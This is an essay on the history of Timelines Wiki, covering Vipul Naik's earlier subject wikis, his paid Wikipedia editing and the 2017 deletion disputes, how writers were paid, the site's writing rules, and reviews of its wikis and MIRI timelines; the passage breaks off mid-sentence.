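# Timelines Wiki: the origins and development of Vipul Naik's chronology project

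## From subject wikis and paid Wikipedia articles to a separate site

Timelines Wiki is a website of chronologies. Each page lists by date the events in the history of one subject, such as a disease or a technology company. Issa Rice hosts the site on his own web domain. Vipul Naik, who has a doctorate in mathematics, has put money into it and reviews its pages. In *Portfolio of Issa Rice*, Rice says he wrote a small fraction of the timelines and thinks Sebastian Sanchez wrote the majority. He lists global health, tech startups and effective altruism among the subjects. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out from evidence how to do the most good.

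A wiki is a website that several people can write and edit together. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of wikis* traces the idea to the programmer Ward Cunningham, who launched the first one in March 1995 and took the name from a Hawaiian word for "quick". Many wikis run on MediaWiki, a free program that Magnus Manske originally developed for Wikipedia. In *Talk:Timeline of wikis*, Naik, who signs his reviews with his first name, lists Timelines Wiki among the many sites that use MediaWiki or its offshoots (Vipul, 2025). MediaWiki doesn't require multiple authors, and Naik's first wikis had, for most purposes, only one.

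### The subject wikis

In December 2006, Naik, then an undergraduate at Chennai Mathematical Institute, wanted a wiki for a problem he had posed in group theory, the branch of algebra that deals with symmetry. He recalled on the Subject Wikis Blog in 2009 that his college had just used a page on a free wiki host to coordinate a discussion about the college moving. He put his own wiki on the same host, and it grew into Groupprops (short for Group Properties), the first of what he came to call subject wikis, reference sites that each cover one academic subject.

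According to Subwiki's *History of subject wikis*, Naik moved Groupprops to a second free host in early 2007 and started wikis there on other areas of mathematics. In March 2008 he bought the domain subwiki.org, and in May he moved all the wikis to it. In January 2009 he installed MediaWiki for many more subjects.

Groupprops, the group theory wiki, drew most of the readers. Google Analytics, which Naik used to count only human visitors, recorded 17,000 pageviews for it from May to December 2008, 99,000 in 2009 and 226,000 in 2010. In 2010 the topology wiki had 20,000, a wiki called Market had 5,600 and the commutative algebra wiki had about 3,000, so Groupprops had nearly nine-tenths of the four wikis' traffic that year. MediaWiki's own counter for Groupprops passed a million in December 2010, but it includes robots; the human pageviews up to then total about 342,000. Naik's Google Analytics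 figures in *Subject wikis* show that the subject wikis together had over one million pageviews a year by 2013 and a little over 1.2 million in 2014.

Naik wrote in *Projects* that as of December 2013 he was not active on any of the subject wikis, which makes the growth in 2014 rather striking. A chronology of an operating company or an ongoing disease program needs updating, whereas a definition in group theory stays correct without maintenance.

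Several habits from these years carried over to Timelines Wiki. Like the subject wikis, it runs on MediaWiki, on a domain owned by one of the people involved, and is meant for reference. Naik intended the subject wikis for people to consult while learning or reviewing a subject, not as a substitute for a textbook. He also measured his work in pageviews from early on, and would soon use them to set wages.

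The source of the labor changed. In *User:Vipul*, Naik calls Groupprops his brainchild and himself its principal contributor, and group theory was the broad area of his doctoral research, so the site's main author was also its expert. As early as March 2009, he reported that people had told him the project was extremely ambitious and needed more people. Rice had similar trouble finding contributors willing to put in a lot of work for another of his wikis, on how to compare causes that compete for effort and money. Expertise in group theory is scarce and slow to acquire, but someone who starts with no special knowledge of cholera can read the sources and put the events in order, and Naik could pay someone to do that.

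### Paying for Wikipedia articles

Naik began paying for Wikipedia articles in April 2015. According to his *Sponsored Wikipedia editing*, he gave Alex K. Chen a grant that ran to the end of the year. Chen got $1 for every 1,000 pageviews of pages he had created before 2015 and $1 for every 500 pageviews of new ones. If Naik had requested or approved a page and found it good enough, he added a one-time payment, normally $25.

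Chen mostly wrote about what interested him. Many of his pages were too short or incomplete to earn the $25, though they still brought in money through pageviews. So Naik tried a shorter list with deadlines and higher prices. Two of the pages he bought from Chen that year were timelines. Chen earned $60 for the one on Reddit, a subject he already cared about. The Uber timeline also started at $60, but Chen missed the deadline. Naik extended it twice, cutting the price each time, and Chen ended up with $35.

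Naik rewrote the terms for 2016. New pages kept the old rate of $2 per 1,000 pageviews, but the rate fell to $1.25 for pages from 2015 and 50 cents for older ones. He also listed articles at fixed prices and set a quota. By each Sunday, Chen had to have finished one article for every week of the year so far, less a small allowance. Naik also experimented with paying Rice by the article. Rice had helped with the mechanics of the first deal and suggested pages for Chen to write.

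On April 17, 2016, Naik looked for more writers on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists. He had more money for the work than people to do it. He mostly wanted writers to spend hours synthesizing information from many scattered sources, so that the next person with the same question would not have to.

Global health came first on Naik's list for two reasons. One was that donors were giving the field large sums, yet he knew of very little quick reading that put its present state in perspective. Three of the four charities that the evaluator GiveWell then ranked highest worked in global health, and those three had received over $50 million in donations in 2015. Naik hoped that better background would help him and other donors judge the value of further donations. The other reason was more speculative. He saw global health as a strange, cutting-edge idea that had become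 the safe choice for philanthropists, and he thought its history might hold lessons for causes that still looked strange, such as animal welfare, research on aging or threats to human existence.

Rice had just finished a timeline of global health and was starting one on deworming. Naik asked for similar pages on malaria, cholera and influenza, and for a timeline of animal welfare, a subject he admitted he knew too little about to guide a newcomer. He had both within about a month. Sanchez, a friend of his who learned of the work through the post, wrote timelines of malaria and cholera and went on to research on aging and healthcare in China. Jesse Clifton wrote timelines of animal welfare and pages on the subject in particular countries, many of which he picked himself.

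These were the recruits who worked out. A group of high school students joined over the summer and did not continue past it, and a second post in December 2016, this time for global health alone, brought in nobody. (That same month Naik pointed readers to his new contract work portal, a public website that lists the work he pays for.)

The writers spoke well of the arrangement. Rice had almost no experience editing Wikipedia when he started. By his account, Naik taught him the basics, from drafting in his own user space to citing enough sources, then helped him find material on each new topic and read every page before it was published. Rice found the work enjoyable and considered it an unusual chance to learn while earning money, but he was unsure whether writing for Wikipedia did as much good as other things he could be doing. A second writer, who covered animal welfare, agreed with the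 praise and said the research would inform his own activism. Naik was paying both men, and they were commenting where he was trying to hire, so their praise is weaker evidence than Rice's doubt.

### The disputes of March 2017

Wikipedia's volunteers are wary of paid writing because a writer may slant an article toward whoever pays for it. They call this a conflict of interest and keep a noticeboard for suspected cases. Naik's plans left him open to this suspicion because he had offered to pay for a page on any organization that had received a grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, or that GiveWell had considered. He was not a public relations agent, but he admired some of these organizations and said he hoped the pages would guide donors. A page he had written himself, on Animal Charity Evaluators, was no longer on Wikipedia when he made the offer.

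In March 2017 an administrator who signs as JzG began deleting related pages, citing unambiguous advertising or promotion. He used speedy deletion, which lets an administrator remove a page without prior discussion in clear cases. Editors can appeal a deletion through Wikipedia's deletion review, and *Deletion review/Log/2017 March* (2017) contains the appeals from that month.

An appeal of March 9 apparently concerns the article on GiveWell. Charles Stewart, who filed it, summarized JzG's reasons: people with a conflict of interest had done a substantial part of the editing, some of the language read as puffery, and it would be better to start over. JzG did not dispute that the subject deserved an article. Stewart answered that a flawed article was better than none, especially with a notice warning readers of the slant, and other editors thought much of the text was worth saving. Inlinetext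 and Doc James voted to delete. Stewart objected that an appeal was not the place to decide that, and that editors who wanted the page gone but did not consider it a plain advertisement should vote to send it to an ordinary deletion debate.

JzG had also deleted the timelines of Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat and LinkedIn, again as promotion. On March 18, an editor named Kingsindian appealed, arguing that speedy deletion is for unambiguous cases and this was not one, since at least two other administrators, Anachronist and DGG, had already told JzG that the material was not unambiguously promotional. Kingsindian did not insist that Wikipedia keep the timelines and did not object to an ordinary debate about deleting them.

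The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A conflict of interest depends on who paid and why, while the rule that JzG invoked depends on how the page reads, and someone can be paid to write a fair chronology of Twitter. JzG's worry about paid editing was reasonable, and Naik's own offer shows why. But it looks like a weak ground for deleting six chronologies without discussion, especially when fellow administrators could not see the promotion in the text.

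In the appeal, Kingsindian pointed to a discussion of many similar articles on the conflict-of-interest noticeboard. Kingsindian did not mention Naik, but Naik names that noticeboard as one of two places where Wikipedia's editors argued over his sponsored writing. By March 29 an administrator had closed the review of the six timelines. That day another editor, Cunard, opened a new review for further timelines that JzG and a second administrator, Premeditated Chaos, had deleted. Cunard wanted them restored because the earlier review had shown the speedy deletions to be controversial.

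Naik stopped sponsoring Wikipedia articles that same month. He attributes the abrupt end to the controversy and says that much of what he paid for is still on Wikipedia.

### Who set up the site, and when

Some of the paid work then went to Timelines Wiki, which Naik describes as managed by Rice "with some funding from me". Rice calls it a wiki that he hosts, and he also owns the domain. Rice is therefore the likelier founder, with Naik as a backer. Neither man calls himself the founder, however, and the division of labor was probably looser than that word suggests. Rice had been writing for Naik for at least a year, and had helped him design the payments before that.

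The launch date is less certain than the roles. Naik mentions the site in his account of 2017, right after describing the end of the Wikipedia work, but gives no day or month. In December 2016 he was still recruiting people to write for Wikipedia, so he presumably had not yet planned to take the work elsewhere. The move therefore probably happened in 2017, most likely in March or later. Rice may have had the site running a little earlier.

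Naik says that the controversy ended his sponsorship of Wikipedia articles and that some of the activity moved, which explains why paid writers were working on Rice's site from 2017 on. He does not say that the deletions led to the creation of Timelines Wiki. The two events happened close together, but that does not show whether Rice built the site for the paid work.

Naik had wanted his pages on Wikipedia because many people would find them there and because strangers might improve them, though he expected such improvements to be rare. A new site had no such audience, and a wage based on pageviews would have paid its writers next to nothing. But on a separate site, no outside administrator could delete a timeline overnight, and Rice and Naik could decide which subjects deserved a page and how much detail to include. Naik also knew from Groupprops that a reference site could start with 17,000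 pageviews in its first months on its own domain and still attract an audience.

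## Choosing topics and paying writers

The subjects covered on Timelines Wiki depended on what Naik would pay for and what writers were willing to write. In rough outline, Sanchez proposed a topic, which Naik could reject. If Naik accepted, Sanchez wrote a draft, got it back with comments and worked through them one at a time. The topic came off Sanchez's list when the finished timeline appeared on Naik's contract work portal.

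### The 2019 planning page

Timelines Wiki has a planning page for Sanchez's work. A version from about mid-2019 lists his topics under four headings: "Requested/Accepted", "Not ready", "Pending timeline" and "To propose".

The "To propose" list has 39 entries, most of them followed by a question mark. Four are Chinese websites (TMall, Baidu, Tencent QQ and Taobao) that Sanchez took from an article on the ten most popular sites of 2019. In support of TMall, he noted that it had over 500 million users a month. A few entries are templates, such as "education in X country" or "X stock exchange", each of which could have become dozens of pages. The rest include skin cancer, shopping and the physics laboratory CERN.

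The list begins with a request that Naik put a ✘ beside any topic he is "not interested in", since that is quicker than striking it out. None of the 39 topics had a ✘ yet. He isn't asked for a reason or an estimate of how many people would read the page.

Accepted topics could wait a long time before work started. The pending list had three topics: Huawei, private health insurance and mycology (the study of fungi). Naik and Sanchez had agreed on mycology on April 30, 2018, more than a year earlier. One of the 39 proposals, a timeline of wikis, became a page, which Naik was reviewing in 2025.

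The two remaining lists have about thirty subjects between them. Some are bare titles and some are drafts with comments. Several are expansions of existing timelines, including those of Airbnb, Slack and Reddit. Sanchez began expanding the timeline of mobile telephony on June 25, 2019. The comments are unsigned, and most are presumably Naik's, although a note beside Reddit says to ask Rice for feedback.

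Sanchez had ticked four of the nine comments on the timeline of food and nutrition in India. He had added the arrival of the potato, for which the reviewer supplied a Wikipedia link but said that better references probably existed. He had also covered ragi (finger millet) and the nutrients that Indian diets tend to lack, such as vitamin B12, and had changed the big picture, a short table summarizing a timeline's periods, to the present tense.

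In the five open comments, the reviewer asked for more material. Two were small requests to cover tamarind, which he called a key seasoning, and the oils that Indians used for cooking. In two others, about the big picture, he wanted a row for the 17th century, when many crops from the Americas reached India, and wanted the 20th century split at independence and again at the green revolution, when new crop varieties and farming methods raised harvests. He told Sanchez, though, to look at the events and see which division of the 20th century fit best. In the last and most demanding comment, he said the draft covered how India produced its food and what nutrients the food contained, but had little on how people processed and cooked it.

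The comments on the WikiLeaks timeline were more about accuracy. The draft listed two blocks of the site by the Thai government in 2010, on August 18 and November 29. The reviewer asked whether it had happened twice, and Sanchez found that the November date was wrong. The reviewer also doubted that WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, ran it alone. Sanchez answered that the timeline also mentioned Heather Marsh and Daniel Domscheit-Berg. For some leaks, the only reference was a page on WikiLeaks' own domain, and the reviewer asked for the leaked files themselves and coverage by someone else. Sanchez marked that request as done too. He had not yet covered the site's software or its switch to encrypted connections.

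These comments are useful, and most would take an hour or more of searching to address. Volunteers can ignore a request like the one about cooking oils. Sanchez hadn't looked it up yet, but he had a reason to.

### The range of subjects

The planning page covers more than seventy subjects, and companies are the largest group. They include Indian conglomerates (Tata Group, Reliance Industries), Chinese phone makers (Huawei, Xiaomi) and American web firms such as Tumblr and Cloudflare. Sanchez had received feedback on a timeline of Y Combinator, which invests in very young startups. The feedback included a request to give more prominence to Jessica Livingston, one of the firm's founders.

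The health topics on Sanchez's lists include clinical trials, telemedicine and private health insurance. His food topics cover India, China, Japan and Belgium, along with veganism. Transport is a smaller field that includes bicycles and the Delhi metro. By 2019 the site also had a timeline of Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the commuter railway around San Francisco. A comment on mobile telephony refers Sanchez to the BART timeline for examples of phone coverage in tunnels.

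The charities include Helen Keller International, which works against blindness and malnutrition, and the Deworm the World Initiative, which supports the treatment of schoolchildren for parasitic worms. Vegan Outreach and Animal Ethics campaign for animals. Effective altruists have taken an interest in all four, so the page still reflects the concerns that led Naik to pay for Wikipedia articles. But most of the page, including the history of Tumblr, has little to do with those concerns.

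Sanchez's lists include few political subjects apart from WikiLeaks and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, but Rice covered some. In August 2017 he earned $655 for new timelines, which matches the amounts under the portal's topic labels for that month, $475 for United States politics and $180 for cryptocurrency.

AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, seems to be a small part of Timelines Wiki. The site has pages on it, including a timeline of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in the field, but none of the seventy-odd subjects on the planning page is about AI safety. The closest is Google Brain, an AI research team at Google, and that was only an idea for an expansion. The planning page is one writer's list at one moment, so AI safety's share of the whole site could well be larger than the list suggests.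 But Sanchez wrote most of the site, so other writers would have to have written a great many pages on AI safety for it to be a major field there.

### What Naik paid

Naik writes that the portal is meant to help him, the workers and outsiders understand the work and its impact. He keeps its code in a public GitHub repository, where each worker has a file that can list tasks the portal does not yet include.

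An entry on the contract work portal lists the worker, the kind of task, where the work appeared, the completion date, the payer and the amount, with details in a notes field. One entry is for a program that Rice began for processing nutrition data. He finished the work on March 2, 2025, and received $60 for five hours, the time limit, at $12 an hour. Another entry is dated May 2020, but Rice had done most of the work in September 2018. The portal's yearly totals therefore depend on when someone finished a task, which may be long after they did most of the work.

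The Contract work portal lists a total of $57,370 paid for creating timelines as of 2026. The table shows this total by year, alongside Rice's earnings for the same kind of task.

| Year | New timelines, all writers | Of which Rice |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 and earlier | about $7,870 | $1,695 |
| 2018 | $13,531 | $675 |
| 2019 | $10,784 | $0 |
| 2020 | $3,979 | $0 |
| 2021 | $4,640 | $0 |
| 2022 | $4,738 | $228 |
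| 2023 | $5,620 | $0 |
| 2024 | $3,419 | $0 |
| 2025 | $2,770 | $0 (to June) |
| 2026 (part of the year) | $23 | – |

The amount for 2017 and earlier is the total minus the amounts for the other years, and presumably nearly all of it belongs to 2017. More than half of the money had been paid by the end of 2019, so the site probably grew fastest in its first three years.

The total also suggests that the site has well over a hundred timelines, and more likely a few hundred, unless Sanchez's prices were far higher than Rice's. If the $57,370 had paid for fewer than a hundred, the average price would have been above $570. Rice earned more than that from new timelines in only one month, the August when he covered both politics and cryptocurrency. At a guessed price of $200 each, the money would have paid for about 290.

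All the contract work listed on the portal comes to $278,012, so new timelines account for about a fifth. The rest includes programming, data entry, research and stipends, as well as updates to existing timelines, which the portal counts separately. Timelines Wiki therefore cost at least the $57,370 spent on new timelines.

### Who did what

Rice's $2,598 is less than 5% of the money paid for new timelines, which fits his own estimate that he wrote a small fraction of the timelines. Pay is an imperfect measure of authorship, since he may have written some pages without separate pay, but other writers clearly did most of the work. If Rice is right about who wrote the majority, Sanchez did most of that work.

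By June 2025 Rice had earned $5,849 for his work on Timelines Wiki, over half of it for work other than new timelines. He received $420 for coding on the site in December 2023 and another $275 a year later. According to the contract work portal, he also recruited other workers and helped manage them.

Naik also paid Rice a stipend on top of his pay for tasks. It was $1,500 a month from March 2017 through April 2018, except for one month when it was slightly less. The portal does not divide the stipend among Rice's several projects, which included Naik's website about donations. Timelines Wiki's first year fell in this period, and the site's apparent cost leaves out any hours Rice worked on it without billing for them.

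His record also helps date the site. In March 2017, the month of the Wikipedia deletions, Rice earned $200 for "content migration". His total pay for Timelines Wiki that year was exactly $200 more than his pay for new timelines, so he was probably moving pages to the new site. His first payment for a new timeline came in April, when he earned $155, apparently for a page about GiveWell, whose Wikipedia article seems to have been among those deleted.

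### Relying on one funder

Naik paid for a steady supply of pages on subjects that few people would write about for free. The case for paying Sanchez was rather weak for the proposed histories of Apple and YouTube, since a volunteer might compile those and readers already had plenty to choose from. It was stronger for food and nutrition in Belgium, and for Helen Keller International, where the people who know the history best mostly work for the charity and have their own reasons to present it well. Rice had trouble finding contributors for another wiki, so it is doubtful that volunteers would have filled this one.

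The drawback is that the site leans toward Naik's interests. He studied in Chennai, and about six of the thirty or so subjects on the two working lists are Indian, including Infosys and the use of Hindi on the web. He has also planned a website of BART's past ridership, fares and schedules, which he works on only when he doesn't feel like doing anything else. This doesn't make the timelines inaccurate, but a detailed page on one railway and none on another doesn't mean that the first has the more important history.

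Naik's priorities could also shift. Payments for new timelines fell by 63% from 2019 to 2020, while payments for all contract work fell by only 7%, so a larger share of the money went to other work, perhaps including updates to old timelines. Volunteer projects can lose momentum too, but they seldom depend so heavily on one person's budget.

Depending on so few writers carried a similar risk. Rice earned nothing for new timelines in 2019, 2020 or 2021, so any additions to the site in those years came from Sanchez and any other writers Naik was paying. There was one man to write about the more than seventy subjects on the 2019 lists.

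## How a timeline is written

Sanchez had the idea for the timeline of wikis in 2019. The access dates in its references suggest that he drafted it around September 2022 and returned to it in August 2024. Naik reviewed it on October 4, 2024 and again on February 9, 2025, and Sanchez was still adding sources in May 2025.

The site's meta pages contain rules for making a timeline. The rules are hard to date, but at least two of them describe what writers on the site were already doing in 2017.

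### The parts of a page

Timelines Wiki's timeline of wikis begins with five sample questions, each with a short answer and instructions for finding it in the full timeline. To learn what came before wikis, for instance, a reader sorts the table by event type and looks for "Prelude". The twelve rows of this type start with a 1945 essay in which the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined a machine that would link documents, and end with the Mosaic web browser of 1993.

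The big picture comes next and splits the history into five periods. Its entry for 2002–2006 explains that wikis spread slowly at first because, before companies began hosting them, anyone who wanted one needed a server and the skill to run it. A writer may finish the big picture last. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* still lacks one because Rice, who built the first version, put it off until he better understood what the foundation had been doing.

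The inclusion criteria come next, followed by the full timeline of about 140 rows. Each row has a year and a description with references. Most also have an event type, and many have an exact date. Statistics, such as a count of Wikipedia's language editions by year, appear below the table, along with a note that Sanchez wrote the initial version.

One row records that Rice launched Timelines Wiki on March 12, 2017, a date missing from Naik's account. The launch fell between the Wikipedia appeals of March 9 and March 18, which makes it more likely that Rice built the site in response to the dispute, though the row doesn't include his motive.

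### What deserves a row

A large subject has more events than anyone would want to read about, so writers must decide what to leave out. The meta page *Inclusion criteria for full timeline in timelines* on Timelines Wiki covers how to do this. It existed by September 30, 2024, when Naik referred to it in feedback on the wiki's *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

Readers can also learn from the criteria what kind of history they are getting. A timeline may have a row for every new organization in a field but few for later changes at old ones, which makes it a history of who entered the field, or it may cover only large organizations. Written criteria also help when one editor takes over from another.

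The timeline of wikis covers early wikis and the early features that shaped them. It doesn't list every wiki, wiki program or site that runs on MediaWiki, but refers readers to separate lists of those.

Clutter tends to come from events that are easy to find in bulk, such as staff changes, blog posts and grants. If a foundation seldom makes grants, each one may be revealing, but if it makes hundreds, they make other events hard to find. As of August 30, 2022, Timelines Wiki gives $50 million as the minimum for including an individual Gates Foundation grant. Rice had apparently been using that figure for five years. His notes on building the timeline include a search for all grants of at least $50 million, whose references he looked up in May 2017.

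Anyone can apply this threshold and check the result, but it is a crude guide to which grants matter. More than half of the Timelines Wiki page's 69 rows are grants, including four from September 2014. Most of these rows give only the recipient and the amount. One records $417 million to the Hispanic Scholarship Fund in October 2015, but not what the money was for. The row on an $87 million grant from July 2011 is more useful because it adds that the recipient, which was building a system for student data, renamed itself inBloom and that the project had failed by April 2014.

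The writer of a full timeline should also start thinking about stopping at 300 rows and treat 500 as a soft upper limit. Beyond that size, it is probably better to split off a separate timeline, because people can take in only so much and very long pages are awkward for browsers and for MediaWiki's editing software. Some material can be moved out of the full timeline sooner. For example, the timeline of Bitcoin once included the version history of Bitcoin Core, the currency's main software, but that history now has its own compact table.

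Much of the detail about money and staff goes on two other websites. Naik's Donations List Website lists as many donations as its editors can find and have time to enter, and Org Watch does the same for people joining and leaving organizations. A timeline needs only the more important staff changes and the donations that changed an organization's course or mattered for some other reason.

Both databases also use tags to connect documents with organizations, which lets in a lot of marginal material. A post about where Animal Charity Evaluators staff were donating in 2017 would not merit a row in a history of MIRI, but the Donations List Website includes it on its MIRI page because one staff member mentions MIRI in one sentence.

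Timelines can include small firsts, such as the start of a blog or a mailing list, which an organization may leave out of its official history. The timeline of GiveWell has rows for early blog posts in which its staff were still working out their main ideas. Timelines can also have rows for an organization's competitors. The Gates timeline doesn't cover the foundation's early years this way. It starts in 2011 and refers readers to other sources for earlier events, including the foundation's own chronology. That saved Rice a good deal of work, but it leaves part of the story to the foundation, which has the most reason to present itself favorably.

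Because of choices like these, the number of rows in a timeline isn't a reliable guide to when an organization was busiest. According to Timelines Wiki's *Representativeness of events in timelines*, the site doesn't guarantee that its events are a representative sample.

### Writing a row

Timelines Wiki's *Detail construction for full timeline in timelines* gives the rules for the text of a row. Writers use the present tense where they can, so that readers follow events as they happen, and "would" for what came later. For example, in a 2006 row of the wiki's GiveWell timeline, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up a charity club with their hedge fund colleagues and enjoy the work so much that it "would ultimately lead them to create GiveWell".

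Readers should be able to understand a row without opening a source, looking someone up or reading another row. The writer adds a few words on who the people were and why they acted, and says why the event turned out to matter. The description should also include any consequences that don't have their own rows.

A writer who must explain why every event matters may be tempted to invent a reason. The timeline of wikis describes HyperCard, a 1987 Macintosh program for linking "cards" of information, as an influence on wikis. One of the row's references backs this up with a passage from a book Cunningham co-wrote, which traces his wiki to an unpublished HyperCard project. The row on ViolaWWW, a 1992 web browser, ends with a similar claim, but its only reference is a web page about the history of HTML.

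Writers should also be careful with what a subject publishes about itself. GiveWell's page of quotations from other people includes one from *Half the Sky*, a book by Nicholas Kristof and Sheryl WuDunn about women in poor countries, suggesting that donors consider using GiveWell. The quotation is accurate, but reviews of the book show that it also suggested Charity Navigator, a charity evaluator that GiveWell had criticized and that had in turn criticized ideas associated with GiveWell. A writer who saw only the quotation would conclude that the book had singled GiveWell out, so the timeline row names both evaluators.

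Writers on the site don't always take this much care. In the timeline of wikis, the May 2010 row on TermWiki, a site for translators' terminology, is mostly the company's own announcement, including its description of itself as a leading provider. In a 2024 review on Timelines Wiki's *Talk:Timeline of Our World in Data*, Naik noticed that many rows paraphrased the views of Our World in Data, a website of global statistics, as if they were the writer's own. He accepted this but suggested a disclaimer. That is easier than finding a second view for every row, but less useful to the reader.

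References should let a reader check each concrete fact in a row, and commentary from the time of the event gives curious readers more to read. For books, the writer should give page numbers. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Bay Area Rapid Transit* cites different pages of J. Allen Whitt's book on urban elites and mass transportation for different rows, but the timeline of wikis cites *Wikis For Dummies* six times without a page number.

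Putting events in order can also expose a mistake in a source. The news site SFGate dated the delivery of BART's first production train car to June 1965. The BART timeline gives November 5, 1971, with a note that SFGate's date doesn't fit the other events.

Timelines Wiki describes its rule on primary sources as slightly different from Wikipedia's. A row about a newspaper article should always cite the article itself. Wikipedia's editors may cite primary sources for plain facts, but they are supposed to rely mainly on secondary sources and leave interpretation to them. The difference matters for a site that collects small firsts, because a Timelines Wiki writer can decide that one of GiveWell's early blog posts was important and cite the post, whereas a Wikipedia editor would want someone else to have said so.

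### Sorting the rows and telling a story

Readers can sort the full timeline by any of several columns, so a row can refer to another event but not to "the row above". In the BART timeline, for example, the row on the January 2016 fare increase gives the dates of the previous increase and the next two. This leads to repetition, since anyone reading straight through meets the same series of fare increases again in 2020, and the page also has a separate table of fares. The last column names the part of the system that each event concerns, so sorting by it gathers the history of the Transbay Tube, the rail tunnel under San Francisco Bay, from the first idea to the start of train service.

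Most people read a timeline straight through, or at least leave the table in its original order. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline coherence and editorial vision* is about the story that the rows form in that order. A timeline with sound inclusion criteria and well-written rows can still be dull. It also needs a few surprises, which may stretch the criteria if they give the reader some insight.

The main example is the first row of the BART timeline, for 1872, when Emperor Norton, a San Franciscan who had proclaimed himself emperor of the United States, called in a newspaper for a bridge and an underwater tube between San Francisco and the East Bay. The row belongs in the timeline because the region eventually built both, though no sensible set of criteria for a railway that opened a century later would require it. The next row is the opening of the Bay Bridge in 1936. Another, for 1946, covers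 a sale that removed an alternative to BART. The Key System, a private trolley operator, was sold to a company that represented car and bus interests and wanted the trolleys gone.

The sources for Norton's proclamations have access dates in June 2017. The meta page mentions the COVID pandemic, so its advice is at least two and a half years newer than the example.

Rows covering the time before the subject existed leave the writer the most freedom and give the reader a first impression. They are hard to write at the start, so the writer should keep coming back to them. Later rows should include just enough about the surroundings, such as population growth or new highways in a timeline about trains, to keep the reader vaguely aware of them. Otherwise a change that had been building for decades will seem sudden when it finally affects the trains.

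The two aims mostly concern different decisions, since sorting limits how a writer words a row and the story affects which rows to include. But they conflict over endings. A row that must make sense by itself has to give the outcome, so readers learn from the first row that the tube gets built. Sorting can also make a surprising row easy to miss. Norton's row has no event type, so sorting by type puts it in the same group as a 2019 debate about banning buskers. I expect most readers of a reference work to accept a spoiled ending if it lets them understand a row wherever they find it.

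### Naik's reviews of the timeline of wikis

In his October 2024 review, signed "Vipul", Naik said that the timeline covered wiki launches very well. He thought it was better than timelines generated by ChatGPT. He noted that Scholarpedia, an encyclopedia written by experts, was missing, and he wanted a column showing who runs each wiki. Sanchez added both.

Naik's broader requests were harder to meet. He wanted more on how wikis had handled philosophical disputes. Sanchez added rows on whether Wikipedia should keep, delete or merge articles on minor subjects, but he found little on neutrality versus opinion, all of it about Wikipedia. Naik also asked how a wiki's number of readers compares with its number of editors, though he admitted that reliable figures were probably hard to get. Sanchez marked this request with a ✘ and invited Naik to suggest new items to make up for it.

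The review of February 2025 had seven comments on particular rows, and Sanchez ticked them all. He merged two rows about the launch of Wikibooks and added one on MediaWiki's release as a program separate from Wikipedia. He also added other large Wikipedias, such as the German and French ones, and the table of language editions. In response to three of the comments, he entered the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, in the new column for those rows, but the column is still blank for Wikipedia itself and its German edition.

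Another comment was about a German parody site. According to its row, the site appeared a week after Encyclopedia Dramatica, which had no row of its own. Sanchez already had a short description of Encyclopedia Dramatica on the talk page, among about 35 rows that were not in the main table. He added a fuller version to the timeline.

Naik's last point was that the timeline had few events after 2017 and none for 2018, 2019 or 2020, though he allowed that little of interest may have happened. The page now has three rows for 2018, one for 2020 and still none for 2019. Two of the 2018 rows are purchases by Fandom, a company that hosts fan wikis. One of these was the purchase of Screen Junkies, a YouTube channel and website known for joke film trailers.

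These rows don't seem to fit the page's own criteria, which are about early wikis. The rows for 2023 and 2024 record Fandom's rank among the world's websites and its number of visitors at arbitrary moments, and Timelines Wiki advises against such figures unless the number or its date has special significance. A timeline of early wikis should have fewer rows after 2017, and Sanchez could reasonably have left 2018 empty too.

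## Reviewing and updating timelines, and how activity has changed

When Naik reviewed the timeline of wikis, its author was still available to make the changes. Other pages have passed from one writer to another or gone years without a new event. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* changed writers, and Naik reviewed it twice in 2024 while a newcomer was working on it.

### The MIRI timeline before the reviews

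Rice wrote the first version in June 2017 from old mailing lists, tax forms and archived websites. He kept a list of missing material at the bottom of the page, and on July 6 he noted which years had few events. The year 2007 had one event then and now has seven, two of which cite sources he looked up on July 8. The page began circulating publicly on July 14, which the timeline lists as an event in MIRI's history.

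Four rows added later cite a private message from May 2022 in which Amy Willey Labenz, MIRI's former chief operating officer, described her own career there. According to two of them, she uncovered an embezzlement in 2009. A tax form confirms the theft, but readers can't look up the message to check her part in it.

According to a notice at the top, the page offers focused coverage only until November 2021 and probably misses important later events. It nevertheless has 17 rows for December 2021 to June 2024. A contributor called Hith presumably wrote many of them. He is apparently the Hithheshwar who, according to Vipul Naik's contract work portal, earned $2,282 in 2024 and nothing in any other year.

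Many of the newer rows differ in tone from Rice's. His row on a $500,000 grant in 2016 quotes the funder's "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. A row for May 2024, on MIRI's replies to government consultations, ends with the claim that "this proactive engagement highlights MIRI's strategic involvement" in AI policy.

### Naik's two reviews

In his first review, on September 30, 2024, Naik asked for five main changes. He wanted one more row, copied from the site's timeline of AI safety. He wanted a longer "big picture" section, because the existing one described Nate Soares as still running MIRI, although Soares had stepped down as executive director in 2023. He also asked for a summary of each year's highlights, written inclusion criteria, and some way of showing whether MIRI's influence had declined.

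On December 8 he reviewed the whole page again, knowing that Hith had limited time left. He repeated the last three requests, which were still open, but not the first two, which Hith had probably dealt with. If so, lengthening the big picture had created a new problem, because Naik now found that its periods overlapped too much to follow. He suggested splitting it into two tables. One would cover MIRI's leaders and what each inherited, changed and left behind. The other would cover developments that didn't coincide with a change of leader, such as the growth of the rationalist community, a movement concerned with clear thinking that formed around blogs by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and others.

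His main complaint about the writing was that many rows read like ChatGPT output. He described a "triumphalist PR tone" in which things keep getting better, with too much telling and not enough showing. He did not say that Hith had used a chatbot. He pointed Hith to the site's existing advice against one-sided descriptions rather than to a rule about AI-written text.

Naik thought this was mostly a problem of tone rather than substance. That seems a little generous, at least for the version that still had the old big picture. Someone who read only its row for January 2024, in which MIRI moves toward "more rigorous theoretical work", would have expected nearly the opposite of what the following rows describe. According to those rows, over the next five months MIRI started a team on AI governance, published a plan to persuade major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI, and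 lost its main theory team.

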